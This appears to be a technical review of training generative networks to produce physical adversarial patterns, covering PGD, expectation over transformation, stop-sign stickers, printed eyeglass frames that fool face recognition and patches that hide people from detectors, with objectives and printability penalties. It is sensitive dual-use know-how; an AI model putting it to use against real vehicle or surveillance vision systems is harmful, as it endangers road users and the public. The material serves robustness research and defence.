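# Training Conditional Generative Models to Produce Physical Adversarial Examples: Difficulties and Remedies

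## Physical adversarial examples and the networks that generate them

A physical adversarial example is a printed or displayed pattern that, when photographed, makes a computer-vision model err. The pattern may be a sticker on a road sign, a poster, a printed shirt or an image on a screen. Researchers study such patterns to learn how the vision models in cars, robots and surveillance systems behave when someone tampers with the scene rather than the computer. They usually find each pattern separately, by slow numerical optimisation. Since about 2018, several groups have tried to train a neural network, called a conditional generator, that takes an input such as a picture of the current scene and outputs a suitable pattern in a single pass. Conditional generators have proved hard to train, partly because printers and cameras distort the pattern and partly because of problems in the training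 process itself.

### Why a pattern that works as pixels can fail on paper

In the original, digital sense, an adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with much stronger random noise.

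The standard way to find the alteration is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it essentially as

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

where $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's fixed weights and $L$ the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. Each step moves every pixel by the same small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi_S$ then pulls the result back into the allowed set $S$, usually the images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random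 points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture from this that an attack using only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

A digital adversarial example can depend on exact pixel values, which change when the image is printed and photographed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of more than 100 studies, attribute this to two steps that a digital attack does not have, manufacturing and re-sampling. During manufacturing, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and paper and ink blur fine detail. During re-sampling, a camera turns the object back into pixels under a particular light, angle and distance.

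Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured how often adversarial images stop working once they are printed and photographed. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone held roughly straight on, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of adversarial images that fooled the classifier in digital form but were classified correctly after printing and photographing. When each pixel could change by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, the rate was 12.5% for a method that takes a single gradient step, 40.4% for a basic iterative method, and 72.2% for an iterative method that aims at the class the model had rated least likely. They suggest that the iterative methods' images are more fragile because they depend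 on delicate co-adaptations between pixels, which the printer and camera destroy. Each figure comes from a batch of about 100 images, so the exact percentages matter less than the order of the methods.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with a more recent classifier in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They printed six images, and the classifier recognised five of the unaltered ones both on screen and on paper. After PGD with a limit of 4 levels, it recognised none on screen but three once the images had been printed and photographed. Nobody can differentiate through a real printer and camera, so PGD has no gradient to follow through them. Xu and colleagues therefore printed and photographed the images at every step, computed the loss on the photograph, and calculated the gradient as if printing had changed nothing. With the same limit of 4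 levels, this attack left no correct predictions on paper. However, it took 113 printouts, all photographed by hand, for just six images, which makes the method impractical for training a network on many thousands of scenes.

### Expectation over transformation

The usual alternative is to simulate the physical world. Expectation over transformation (EoT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced, optimises a pattern for its average effect over many random changes of position, angle, size and colour. In symbols, it looks for

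$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{t\!arget}\mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image or surface texture, $x'$ is the altered one, and $t$ is a transformation drawn from a chosen distribution $T$. $P(y_{t\!arget}\mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class the attacker wants. The function $d$ measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference.

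In each iteration on a flat pattern, the program first draws a batch of random transformations. One might turn the pattern by 12 degrees and darken it slightly; another might enlarge it by a tenth and add grain. The program applies each transformation to the current pattern and runs the resulting simulated photographs through the model. It then computes the attack loss for each photograph, which is the part of the objective that measures how well the pattern misleads the model, and averages these losses. Next, it works backwards through the model and the transformations to find how changing each pixel of the pattern would change the average. It changes the pixels by a small step in the direction that improves the attack and clips any values outside the valid range. The next iteration uses new random transformations, so the pattern cannot end up working for one view only.

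Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images so that the classifier would assign each one to a randomly chosen wrong class. In simulation, it did so in an average of 96.4% of new random views. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered shell and photographed it 100 times from different sides. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball, altered to be classified as an espresso, as one in 59 of 100 photographs. The 3D printer reproduced the colours with noticeable errors, but the simulation had allowed for that by rescaling each colour channel at random, by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3.

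Athalye and colleagues found that robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a stronger and so more visible alteration. EoT also does not guarantee robustness to conditions outside the simulated range. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how to evaluate printed patterns, still describes EoT as common practice, together with extra loss terms that keep patterns smooth and printable.

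### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known case of a single optimised pattern is a set of black and white stickers for a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, call their method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. Besides printing errors and changing viewpoints, they had to deal with two constraints that a digital attack escapes: an attacker can alter the sign but not the street behind it, and the alteration has to be strong enough for a camera to register. Their objective is

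$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, and the mask $M_x$ is zero everywhere except where the stickers will go, so the optimiser can change only those areas. The first term keeps the alteration small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the attack loss $J$, averaged over pictures $x_i$ of the sign, where $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y^{*}$ is the wrong class, and $T_i$ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in each picture. Unlike Athalye and colleagues, Eykholt and colleagues mixed synthetic changes with real photographs of signs at various distances and angles, because they expected pure simulation to miss some physical effects.

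In stationary tests, from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, the classifier misclassified the stop sign with abstract stickers as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every picture. In video from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph, it made this mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering caused the same mistake in 66.67% of the stationary tests. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves on 17 kinds of sign, and they cropped each picture by hand before classifying it. With roughly random crops, the rate for the abstract stickers fell to about 70%. The margin was also sometimes small. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave the speed limit sign a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

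The stop-sign stickers were designed for one object, whereas *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) had optimised a pattern to work in any scene. In this literature, a patch is an adversarial pattern that fills one region of the picture and can look like anything. Brown and colleagues averaged the attack loss over random background images, locations and transformations. When they put the resulting sticker on a table next to a banana, the classifier's output changed from banana with 97% confidence to toaster with 99%. A pattern that is optimised once and then used unchanged across many scenes is called a static patch.

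### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

Both sets of results assume that the attacker can inspect the victim model, which is the classifier, detector or steering model that the pattern is meant to mislead. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) define the usual terms in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. A black-box attacker can optimise the pattern on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and hope that it also misleads the victim. The pattern's transferability is how well it does this. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer.

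Fooling a model that an attack was not trained against is usually harder. Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four ImageNet classifiers and tested it on a fifth. To fool the fifth reliably, the patch had to be much larger than an alteration needs to be when it attacks one known model on one known image. They also showed a printed patch to a phone app they had not trained against, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a good part of the picture. Eykholt and colleagues tested RP2 only in white-box attacks, which left open whether its attacks transfer to other models.

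Studies report success in two main ways. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the victim model is wrong in the intended way. Eykholt and colleagues compute it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{\text{clean photo right and altered photo classified as } y^{*}\}}{\#\{\text{clean photo right}\}}$$

with both photographs taken from the same distance and angle, so that the pattern gets no credit for errors the model would have made anyway. For object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they find, many studies use average precision. This is the area under the curve of precision (how many of the reported objects are real) against recall (how many of the real objects the detector reports). Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DynamicPAE*, a study of scene-dependent patches, write AP50 for average precision when only detections with at least 50% confidence count. In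 most other work on detection the 50 stands for the required overlap between boxes. A lower AP50 means a stronger attack. Their ASR also has its own definition: an attack succeeds if the detector's confidence in the target falls below 0.5. Percentages from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even under the same name.

### Networks that output patterns

A conditional generator replaces the search for a pattern with a network that has learned to produce one. In the common design, an encoder compresses the input, such as a camera image, into a latent vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and a decoder expands that vector into the pixels of the pattern. During training, the program pastes the pattern into a scene, runs the victim model on the scene, and backpropagates the attack loss through the victim model into the generator. It updates only the generator's weights.

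The designs come from ordinary image generation, where three families matter for this subject:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns latent vectors into images, and the discriminator tries to tell these images from real ones. Each improves in response to the other, which can give very realistic images but also makes the training prone to oscillate or break down.
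- A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder together to reproduce their input. An extra penalty keeps the latent vectors close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that nearby vectors decode to similar images. Training is usually calmer than for a GAN and the images are blurrier.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps, which gives high quality but normally takes many passes through the network.

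All of these learn from a large set of real images. An attack generator has no such set of examples, because nobody knows in advance what the right pattern for a given scene looks like. It learns only from how the victim model responds to its patterns, unless the designer adds another objective, such as using a discriminator to keep the patterns realistic.

The most common failure is mode collapse. In a GAN, this means the generator produces only a few kinds of image, whatever latent vector it receives. A conditional attack generator that collapses produces nearly the same pattern for every scene. Hu and colleagues trained a generator against YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, and at first got patches that differed only in faint pixel-level detail, which they attributed to noisy gradients from the simulated physical variation. These patches still misled the detector. A collapsed generator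 can therefore look successful if one checks only the attack loss, even though it has only used extra computation to find a static patch.

### One objective and three ways of pursuing it

The problem that these generators are supposed to solve fits in one line. In slightly simplified form, Hu and colleagues look for

$$G^{*} = \arg\min_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{X,\,t,\,P}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(X \oplus_{t} G(P))\big)\Big]$$

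$X$ is the true scene, and $P$ is the attacker's partial view of it, such as one camera image from a different position and a rough idea of where the patch will appear. The generator $G$ outputs the pattern $G(P)$ for that view. The operator $\oplus_t$ inserts the pattern into the scene under a random transformation $t$. For a patch, it replaces the pixels in one region with the rotated, scaled and recoloured pattern. $F$ is the victim model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is low when $F$ errs as intended, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenes, views and transformations.

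The older methods are special cases of the same formula. Requiring $G$ to give the same output for every $P$ produces a static patch. Using only one scene and adjusting the pattern's pixels directly gives PGD with EoT on a single image. Hu and colleagues compared all three methods in simulation, placing small patches on pictures of people from COCO, a standard photo collection. They attacked YOLOv5s, a small version of the detector, which had an AP50 of 79.0% without an attack.

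| Approach | Work in advance | Work for 32 new images | Adapts to the scene | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with EoT on each image | none | about 297 seconds | yes | 27.0% |
| Static patch (three earlier methods) | hours of optimisation | none | no | 39.3% to 48.2% |
| Trained generator | hours of training | about 0.1 seconds | yes | 16.3% |

The generator beats PGD, which optimises separately for every image, because random variation slows PGD so much that even 2,048 steps were not enough for it to catch up. Without the variation, 128 steps of PGD brought AP50 down to 3.4% in about 18 seconds, while the generator reached only 13.7%. Hu and colleagues concede that PGD might also win under random variation if it ran long enough. The generator reached an AP50 of 28.8% after 0.7 hours of training, whereas one of the static methods was still at 39.6% after 7.8 hours. All of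 these are white-box figures from the developers of the generator, who also ran the competing methods.

The first reason to use a generator is speed. Testing a detector on 100,000 images would take more than ten days with PGD at the pace in the table, and about five minutes with a trained generator on the same kind of hardware.

A second reason is adversarial training, the main method for making models more robust. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a nested problem,

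$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

in which the inner part looks for the worst alteration $\delta$ of each training image and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. The inner search has to run again for every image each time it comes up in training. For small digital alterations this is affordable, and Mądry and colleagues obtained a classifier for small images that kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. For patches under simulated physical variation, with several minutes per batch, it hardly is. A fast generator could stand in for the inner search, at least in principle. Hu and colleagues think that adversarial training should also work as a defence against scene-dependent patches, but they did not test it and leave it as an open problem.

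The third reason is adaptation. A printed patch is fixed, so its effect depends on the camera's path, the distance, the target's pose and the surroundings, as *AdvScene* stresses. A scene-conditioned patch, which a generator produces from an observation of the current scene, could adapt to such changes and so give a better estimate of the worst case. This requires a medium that can change its colours, which paper cannot do. Hu and colleagues connected their generator to a camera and a display.

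Four difficulties can prevent this objective from producing a useful generator. Training can be unstable, with losses that swing or gradients that grow without limit. The generator may ignore its input and collapse to one pattern. Its patterns may lack printability, meaning that printing and photographing do not preserve their colours and details. And because the gradients come from one particular model, the patterns may exploit quirks of that model and have little effect on others.

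## 2018 to 2019: training a generator against a discriminator and a victim model

In 2018 and 2019, several groups built attack generators by adding a victim model to a GAN. They kept the discriminator because the attack loss alone puts no limit on how strange a pattern can look. A discriminator can learn from pictures of real glasses what makes a pair look ordinary, even though no formula captures this.

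In this design, the generator $G$ receives gradients from two networks. The discriminator $D$ keeps learning during training, and its gradient shows how to make the output look more real. The victim model $F$ has fixed weights, and its gradient shows how to change the output so that $F$ makes the intended mistake. Up to differences of notation, the objective is

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x',z}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x'\oplus G(z)))\big]$$

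Here $x$ is a real example of the thing to imitate, $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real, and $z$ is a random latent vector. The first two terms are the ordinary GAN loss. The third is the attack loss, where $x'$ is the picture to which the pattern is applied and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight.

As in any GAN, training can oscillate or collapse. Even in a stable GAN, the attack loss creates a conflict, because a change that misleads the victim model often makes the image look less real.

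### How one gradient swamps the other

For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, and the discriminator's gradient would change them by $(0.1,\,0)$ while the victim's would change them by $(-8,\,6)$. These vectors have lengths 0.1 and 10. With $\alpha = 1$ they add up to $(-7.9,\,6)$, which is almost the same as the victim's change alone, so the discriminator has almost no influence.

Setting $\alpha = 0.01$ turns the sum into $(0.02,\,0.06)$, a compromise between the two gradients. But once the generator misleads the victim with high confidence, the victim's gradient may shrink a hundredfold. Its weighted gradient is then only $(-0.0008,\,0.0006)$, and the sum comes almost entirely from the discriminator. A fixed weight that suits one stage of training can therefore fail at the next, so later work adjusts the weight automatically.

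The directions of the two vectors matter as well as their lengths. In the example, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, so they point in mostly opposite directions. If the cosine were −1, every step that helped one goal would harm the other, whatever the weight.

### Adversarial generative nets

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, applied this design to a physical object. Their adversarial generative nets (AGNs) produce colour patterns for eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer. Sharif et al. call untargeted attacks "dodging" and targeted ones "impersonation".

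They first trained an ordinary GAN on real frames. They transferred the colours and textures from 8,340 product pictures onto a single frame shape, twice for each picture, to get 16,680 training images. They also moved the colours into the range that their printer could reproduce. The generator turned 25 random numbers into a frame image of 64 by 176 pixels. They began the attack after 200 passes through the data, when the generator could produce realistic and varied frames.

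In the attack phase, the program alternates between the two trainable networks. In one iteration, it updates the discriminator on a batch of real and generated frames. In the next, it generates frames, places them on photographs of the wearer and runs the victim model. If this misleads the victim, training stops. Otherwise the program computes the discriminator's direction $d_1$ and the victim's direction $d_2$ for the generated images, shortens the longer of the two to the length of the shorter, and combines them:

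$$d = \kappa\, d_1 + (1-\kappa)\, d_2$$

It then backpropagates $d$ through the generator. After trying several values, Sharif and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.25, which gives the attack three quarters of the weight.

In the two-pixel example, this rule shortens the victim's gradient to $(-0.08,\,0.06)$, and the combined step is $(-0.035,\,0.045)$. The two gradients now have equal lengths but still conflict in direction. The step moves the first pixel against the discriminator's gradient, so the output looks slightly less real. With $\kappa = 0.5$ the step would be $(0.01,\,0.03)$, which helps both goals a little.

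Sharif and colleagues limited this conflict by stopping training early. They allowed at most one pass through the frame images, because longer runs produced conspicuous frames. For the physical trials, they stopped sooner if the average probability of the correct person fell below 0.005 or that of the impersonation target rose above 0.990. If they kept the batch size of 260 from pretraining, one pass is about 64 iterations, only half of which update the generator.

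### The trials with printed glasses

Three members of the team wore the printed frames. Each tried to dodge recognition and to impersonate someone else against four networks, two that could recognise 10 people and two that could recognise 143. For each attempt, the researchers trained a generator on 45 photographs of the wearer in different head poses, sampled 48 patterns from it, and printed the one that worked best in digital tests. They then filmed the wearer indoors, moving their head at a fixed distance from the camera, and tested about 75 frames per video.

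In dodging attacks, the networks misidentified the wearer in 97% of frames on average and 81% in the worst case. An earlier method by the same group, which optimises one pattern at a time, averaged 67%. Impersonation was much less reliable. In the attempts the researchers counted as successful, the networks identified the wearer as the target in 68% of frames on average, compared with 31% for the earlier method. Individual results ranged from 3% to 100%, and in four of the twelve cases no frame passed the confidence threshold a cautious operator might set.

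The 68% also excludes failed attempts. When an impersonation failed, the researchers picked another target at random, and they tried 22 targets to get the 12 successes. They attribute the failures mainly to patterns with many nearly pure black or white pixels, which they could not reproduce physically. Pretraining had used only printable frames, so the attack gradient had probably pushed the generator's output away from them.

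In a second set of trials, the wearers kept their heads still while the brightness of the room changed. The researchers included a model of the lighting in training, and dodging succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. When they left it out for one wearer, that person's dodging rate dropped from 88% to 40%.

In a survey, 301 people rated real frame designs as real 61% of the time, AGN frames 47%, and digital patterns from the earlier method 31%. The rating for AGN frames fell as the attack became harder, from 52% for dodging by one person to 38% for frames meant to work for many people. When Sharif and colleagues trained one generator on a large group, it began to produce patterns that did not resemble glasses. They then split the group into clusters of ten similar faces and trained one generator per cluster, which gave less conspicuous frames. The pretrained GAN was the same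 in every case, so these differences come from the attack loss.

The trials show that the combination of pretraining, equalised gradients and early stopping works. Sharif and colleagues did not test the method with one of the three removed, so it is unclear which of them are necessary.

### AdvGAN, the digital counterpart

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, used the same three networks for purely digital attacks. Their generator, AdvGAN, takes a digital image $x$ and outputs a faint alteration $G(x)$ of the whole image. The discriminator compares $x + G(x)$ with unaltered images. The loss has three parts:

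$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \max(0,\, \lVert G(x)\rVert_2 - c)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the attack loss. The last term is zero until the size of the alteration exceeds $c$, then grows with it. Xiao and colleagues note that this term can also stabilise GAN training. For the same reason, they replaced the logarithms in the GAN loss with squared errors, a change other researchers had introduced for ordinary GANs.

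The AdvGAN paper compared three versions of the loss on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, with the same limit on the change to each pixel. An attack loss with a plain size penalty misled the victim in 86.2% of cases. Replacing that penalty with the size term above raised the rate to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%. A likely reason the discriminator did not weaken the attack is that AdvGAN starts from a real image and may change it only slightly, so the output is close to realistic whatever the attack loss does. The experiment measured final success, so it provides little evidence about stability during training.

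AdvGAN also worked on larger photographs, misleading an ImageNet classifier on all 100 test images. When people had to choose the more realistic of an original and its altered version, they picked the altered one 49.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Xiao and colleagues did not print out any of these images.

Several variants followed. *AdvGAN++* (2019) gives the generator internal features of the image instead of its pixels and reports higher success rates. *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network* (2018) applies a GAN to digital pictures of faces.

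### Generators that take a class label

Other groups did not start from an original image. In a class-conditional GAN, the generator takes a random vector and a label, such as "7", and generates a new image of that class. For an attack, the image should still look like a 7 to people, but the victim model should classify it as another digit, such as 2. The label is necessary because, without an original image, nothing else specifies what the new image should show.

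Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, added an attack loss to a class-conditional GAN. When the goal was to make the victim classify a 1 or a 7 as a 2, the generated digits grew marks at their ends and began to turn into a 2. The attack loss, which an ordinary GAN lacks, caused this by rewarding the generator for raising the victim's confidence even after the victim was wrong. Tsai therefore set the attack loss to zero for every image that already misled the victim, and the marks disappeared from the samples shown.

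Yu, Song and Lu (2019), in *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, report low-quality images and unstable training when one network generates the adversarial image directly. They pretrained the GAN without a victim model and took an ordinary GAN training step at regular intervals during the attack. In a second version, the generator outputs a normal image and a separate perturbation, which the program adds together. This version could also become unstable if the perturbation was too small, so they added a loss term to control its size. The direct version did well on pairs of similar shape, such as pullover and coat, and badly on pairs such as trouser and sneaker. They show sample images but no training curves, so it is unclear how much of the instability would have occurred without a victim model.

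### What a Wasserstein loss can and cannot repair

The usual remedy for the instability of GANs themselves is the Wasserstein loss. An ordinary discriminator outputs a probability. If it learns to recognise every generated image with near certainty, its output hardly changes when the image improves slightly, and the generator gets almost no useful gradient. A Wasserstein GAN replaces the probability with an unbounded score. A further term, the gradient penalty, keeps the slope of the score close to 1:

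$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[(\lVert\nabla_{\tilde{x}} D(\tilde{x})\rVert_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

The points $\tilde{x}$ lie on straight lines between real and generated images. This keeps the discriminator's gradient from vanishing or exploding but does not affect the victim's gradient.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used this loss and kept the victim out of training. They trained a class-conditional GAN on ordinary images, froze it, and then searched for a latent vector whose picture the victim misclassified. They attacked two digit classifiers with proven resistance to small alterations, and people recognised the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made to mislead one and 88.8% of those made to mislead the other. No attack gradient reaches the generator's weights, so the only possible training instability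 is the GAN's own, but every picture requires a new search.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, separated the two problems in another way. They too began with a Wasserstein-type GAN trained on ordinary images. They then copied the generator and trained the copy to mislead the victim while staying close to the original's output for the same random vector and label. This second stage does not use the discriminator, so it avoids training two networks against each other. The attack loss still competes with the distance to the original. On MNIST, the copies misled victims trained to resist PGD in 90.0% to 99.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues did not ask people whether the pictures still showed the intended digits, so some of these successes may be pictures that had changed class.

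### Measuring the conflict

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) gives the most direct evidence that the GAN loss and the attack loss conflict. The paper computes the cosine between the gradients of the two losses at each training step. For random vectors with this many dimensions, the cosine would rarely be further from zero than 0.001. When both losses were used from the start, it moved towards −1 as training went on, so the gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions. The conflict was much weaker when the GAN was first trained alone and the attack loss was added afterwards. The GAN used the Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty, so the usual remedy for unstable GANs did not remove the conflict.

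One gradient also dominated the other. The share of generated images that misled the victim quickly rose to almost 100%, while the images became visibly unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues responded with two changes. They multiplied the two losses after passing each through the function

$$s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & \text{if } l \le 0 \\ 2 + l & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attack loss $l$ is positive while the victim is still right and negative once it is wrong. The slope of $s$ is 1 for positive $l$ and shrinks quickly for negative $l$. At $l = -5$ it is about 0.007, so an image that already misleads the victim by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the attack gradient. This is a gradual version of Tsai's cut-off. They also applied the combined loss in only a randomly chosen share of the steps and used the GAN loss alone in the rest, so that training against the discriminator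 could repair the images.

With these changes, people recognised the intended digit in 80% of the images that misled a provably robust classifier. For one combination, a 0 that the victim was meant to read as a 1, the generator produced no successful image.

The attack loss can quickly damage a GAN that is already well trained. Dunn and colleagues showed this on ImageNet with BigGAN, a large published generator that had taken about 100,000 steps to train. Within 40 further steps with the attack loss, it misled the victim more than 99% of the time. For attacks on a specific class, about 100 steps were typically enough for over 10% of the images to succeed, but the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, typically fell from 70 to 12. They speculate that longer training would restore some of the quality, but did not test this.

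### A new generator for every target

Most of these generators work for only one target and one victim model. Tsai calls this a clear downside of the method, because each new target or change to the victim requires another round of training. Dunn and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of the ten digits as target, plus one for attacks without a specific target. In AdvGAN, the target appears only in the loss, so a new target also requires a new generator.

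Retraining is often quick if a pretrained GAN is available. Tsai needed only a few passes through the data. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly trained a victim on the generator's images until it classified almost all of them correctly. Each time, they retrained the original pretrained GAN against the new victim for 5,000 steps, and over 80% of its images then misled that victim. The victim had not become resistant even after 30 rounds. In *AI-GAN* (2020) and its follow-up, *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021), the generator takes the image and the target label as input, so one generator can handle many target labels.

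| Work | Input to the generator | What keeps the output realistic during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | random vector | discriminator, early stopping |
| Xiao and colleagues | digital image | discriminator, size limit |
| Tsai | random vector and labels | discriminator |
| Yu and colleagues | random vector and label | discriminator, ordinary GAN steps |
| Song and colleagues | random vector and label | frozen generator |
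| Wang and colleagues | random vector and label | distance to the original generator |
| Dunn and colleagues | random vector and label | discriminator, ordinary GAN steps |

None of these generators takes a varying physical scene as input. Only Sharif and colleagues tested physical objects, and in their work the wearer's pose and the lighting affect the attack loss during training but are not inputs to the generator. Changing the random vector therefore changes the frame without adapting it to the current pose, and each printed frame is a static patch. PhysGAN was an early attempt to give the generator the scene as input.

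## 2019 to 2025: making generated patterns survive printing and photographing

The printed glasses of Sharif and colleagues showed that pretraining a generator on printable colours does not guarantee printable attack patterns. The two main remedies are to add penalties to the objective for patterns that print badly, and to place a simulator of the printer and camera between the pattern and the victim model.

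Patches can lose much of their effect when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that object detectors had an average confidence of 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with patches inserted digitally, and 0.90 with the same patches printed as stickers. Printing changed 99.34% of the pixels on average, although this figure doesn't measure how much they changed. Pixel values also varied from one moment to the next under controlled conditions.

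### From the file to the victim model

A printer converts each pixel's value into amounts of ink or toner. If a pattern contains a pure red pixel and the strongest red the printer can produce is duller, no later step can restore the original colour. The ink also spreads, so neighbouring pixels mix. According to the survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues, high-resolution printers and smooth art paper preserve more of a pattern's detail.

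The colour a camera records from a printed pattern depends on the lighting. A shadow darkens the printed colours, and a yellow lamp changes the balance between the colour channels. Outdoors, the recorded colour also depends on distance, because air scatters light and shifts a distant object's colour towards that of the sky (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*).

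A filter in front of the camera's sensor blurs the light slightly, because very fine regular detail would otherwise appear as false stripes. Each sensor element then averages the light that reaches it, so when the camera is far away, many printed pixels become a single colour. Finally, the camera's image signal processor (ISP) fills in the colours that each element did not measure, removes noise, corrects the white balance and often sharpens the picture.

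An optimiser needs a gradient through this whole chain, and a single step without a usable derivative blocks it.

| Step | What it can lose | Is there a gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | strong colours, fine detail | no |
| Light and air | brightness, colour balance, contrast | yes, if a formula simulates them |
| Lens and filter | fine detail | yes, if simulated as a blur |
| Sensor | detail smaller than one element, slight differences in brightness | yes for averaging, no for rounding |
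| Image signal processor | fine texture, original colours | no, in a real camera |

Rounding has no useful gradient because a tiny change in its input usually leaves the output unchanged. The ISP poses a different obstacle because, as *All You Need is RAW* (2021) explains, its modules are non-differentiable proprietary hardware whose behaviour the user does not know.

### Penalties for unprintable colours and fine detail

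The two most common penalties are the non-printability score and total variation. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used both for a patch that hides people from the detector YOLOv2. They took them from earlier work on eyeglass frames by Sharif's group. Their objective is

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

where $L_{obj}$ is the attack loss, here the detector's highest confidence that the image contains an object. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from trial and error.

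The non-printability score adds up, over all pixels of the patch $P$, the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable ones:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p\in P}\;\min_{c\in C}\,|p-c|$$

Suppose $C$ contains only a dull red, (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and a dark grey, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with each channel running from 0 to 1. A pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), is $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2+0.1^2}=0.3$ from the dull red and about 0.91 from the grey, so it adds 0.3 to the score. A pure black pixel is closest to the grey and adds 0.17. A pixel that is already dull red adds nothing. The total score for these three pixels is 0.47, and gradient descent on it moves the pure red pixel towards dull red and the black pixel towards grey. To build $C$ in practice, researchers can print a palette, photograph it and keep a few dozen representative colours.

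Total variation measures how much each pixel differs from the neighbours below it and to its right:

$$L_{tv} = \sum_{p\in P}\sqrt{d_{\downarrow}(p)^2+d_{\rightarrow}(p)^2}$$

Here $d_{\downarrow}(p)$ and $d_{\rightarrow}(p)$ are the differences in brightness between pixel $p$ and these two neighbours. A pixel with brightness 0.5 contributes $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$ if its neighbours have brightness 0.8 and 0.9, but only 0.05 if they have 0.53 and 0.54. A square of 10 by 10 pixels has a total variation of 10 if its left half is black and its right half is white, and about 133 if its black and white pixels form a chessboard. Both squares have the same non-printability score because they use the same colours equally often, but a slight blur would turn the chessboard grey and barely affect the other square.

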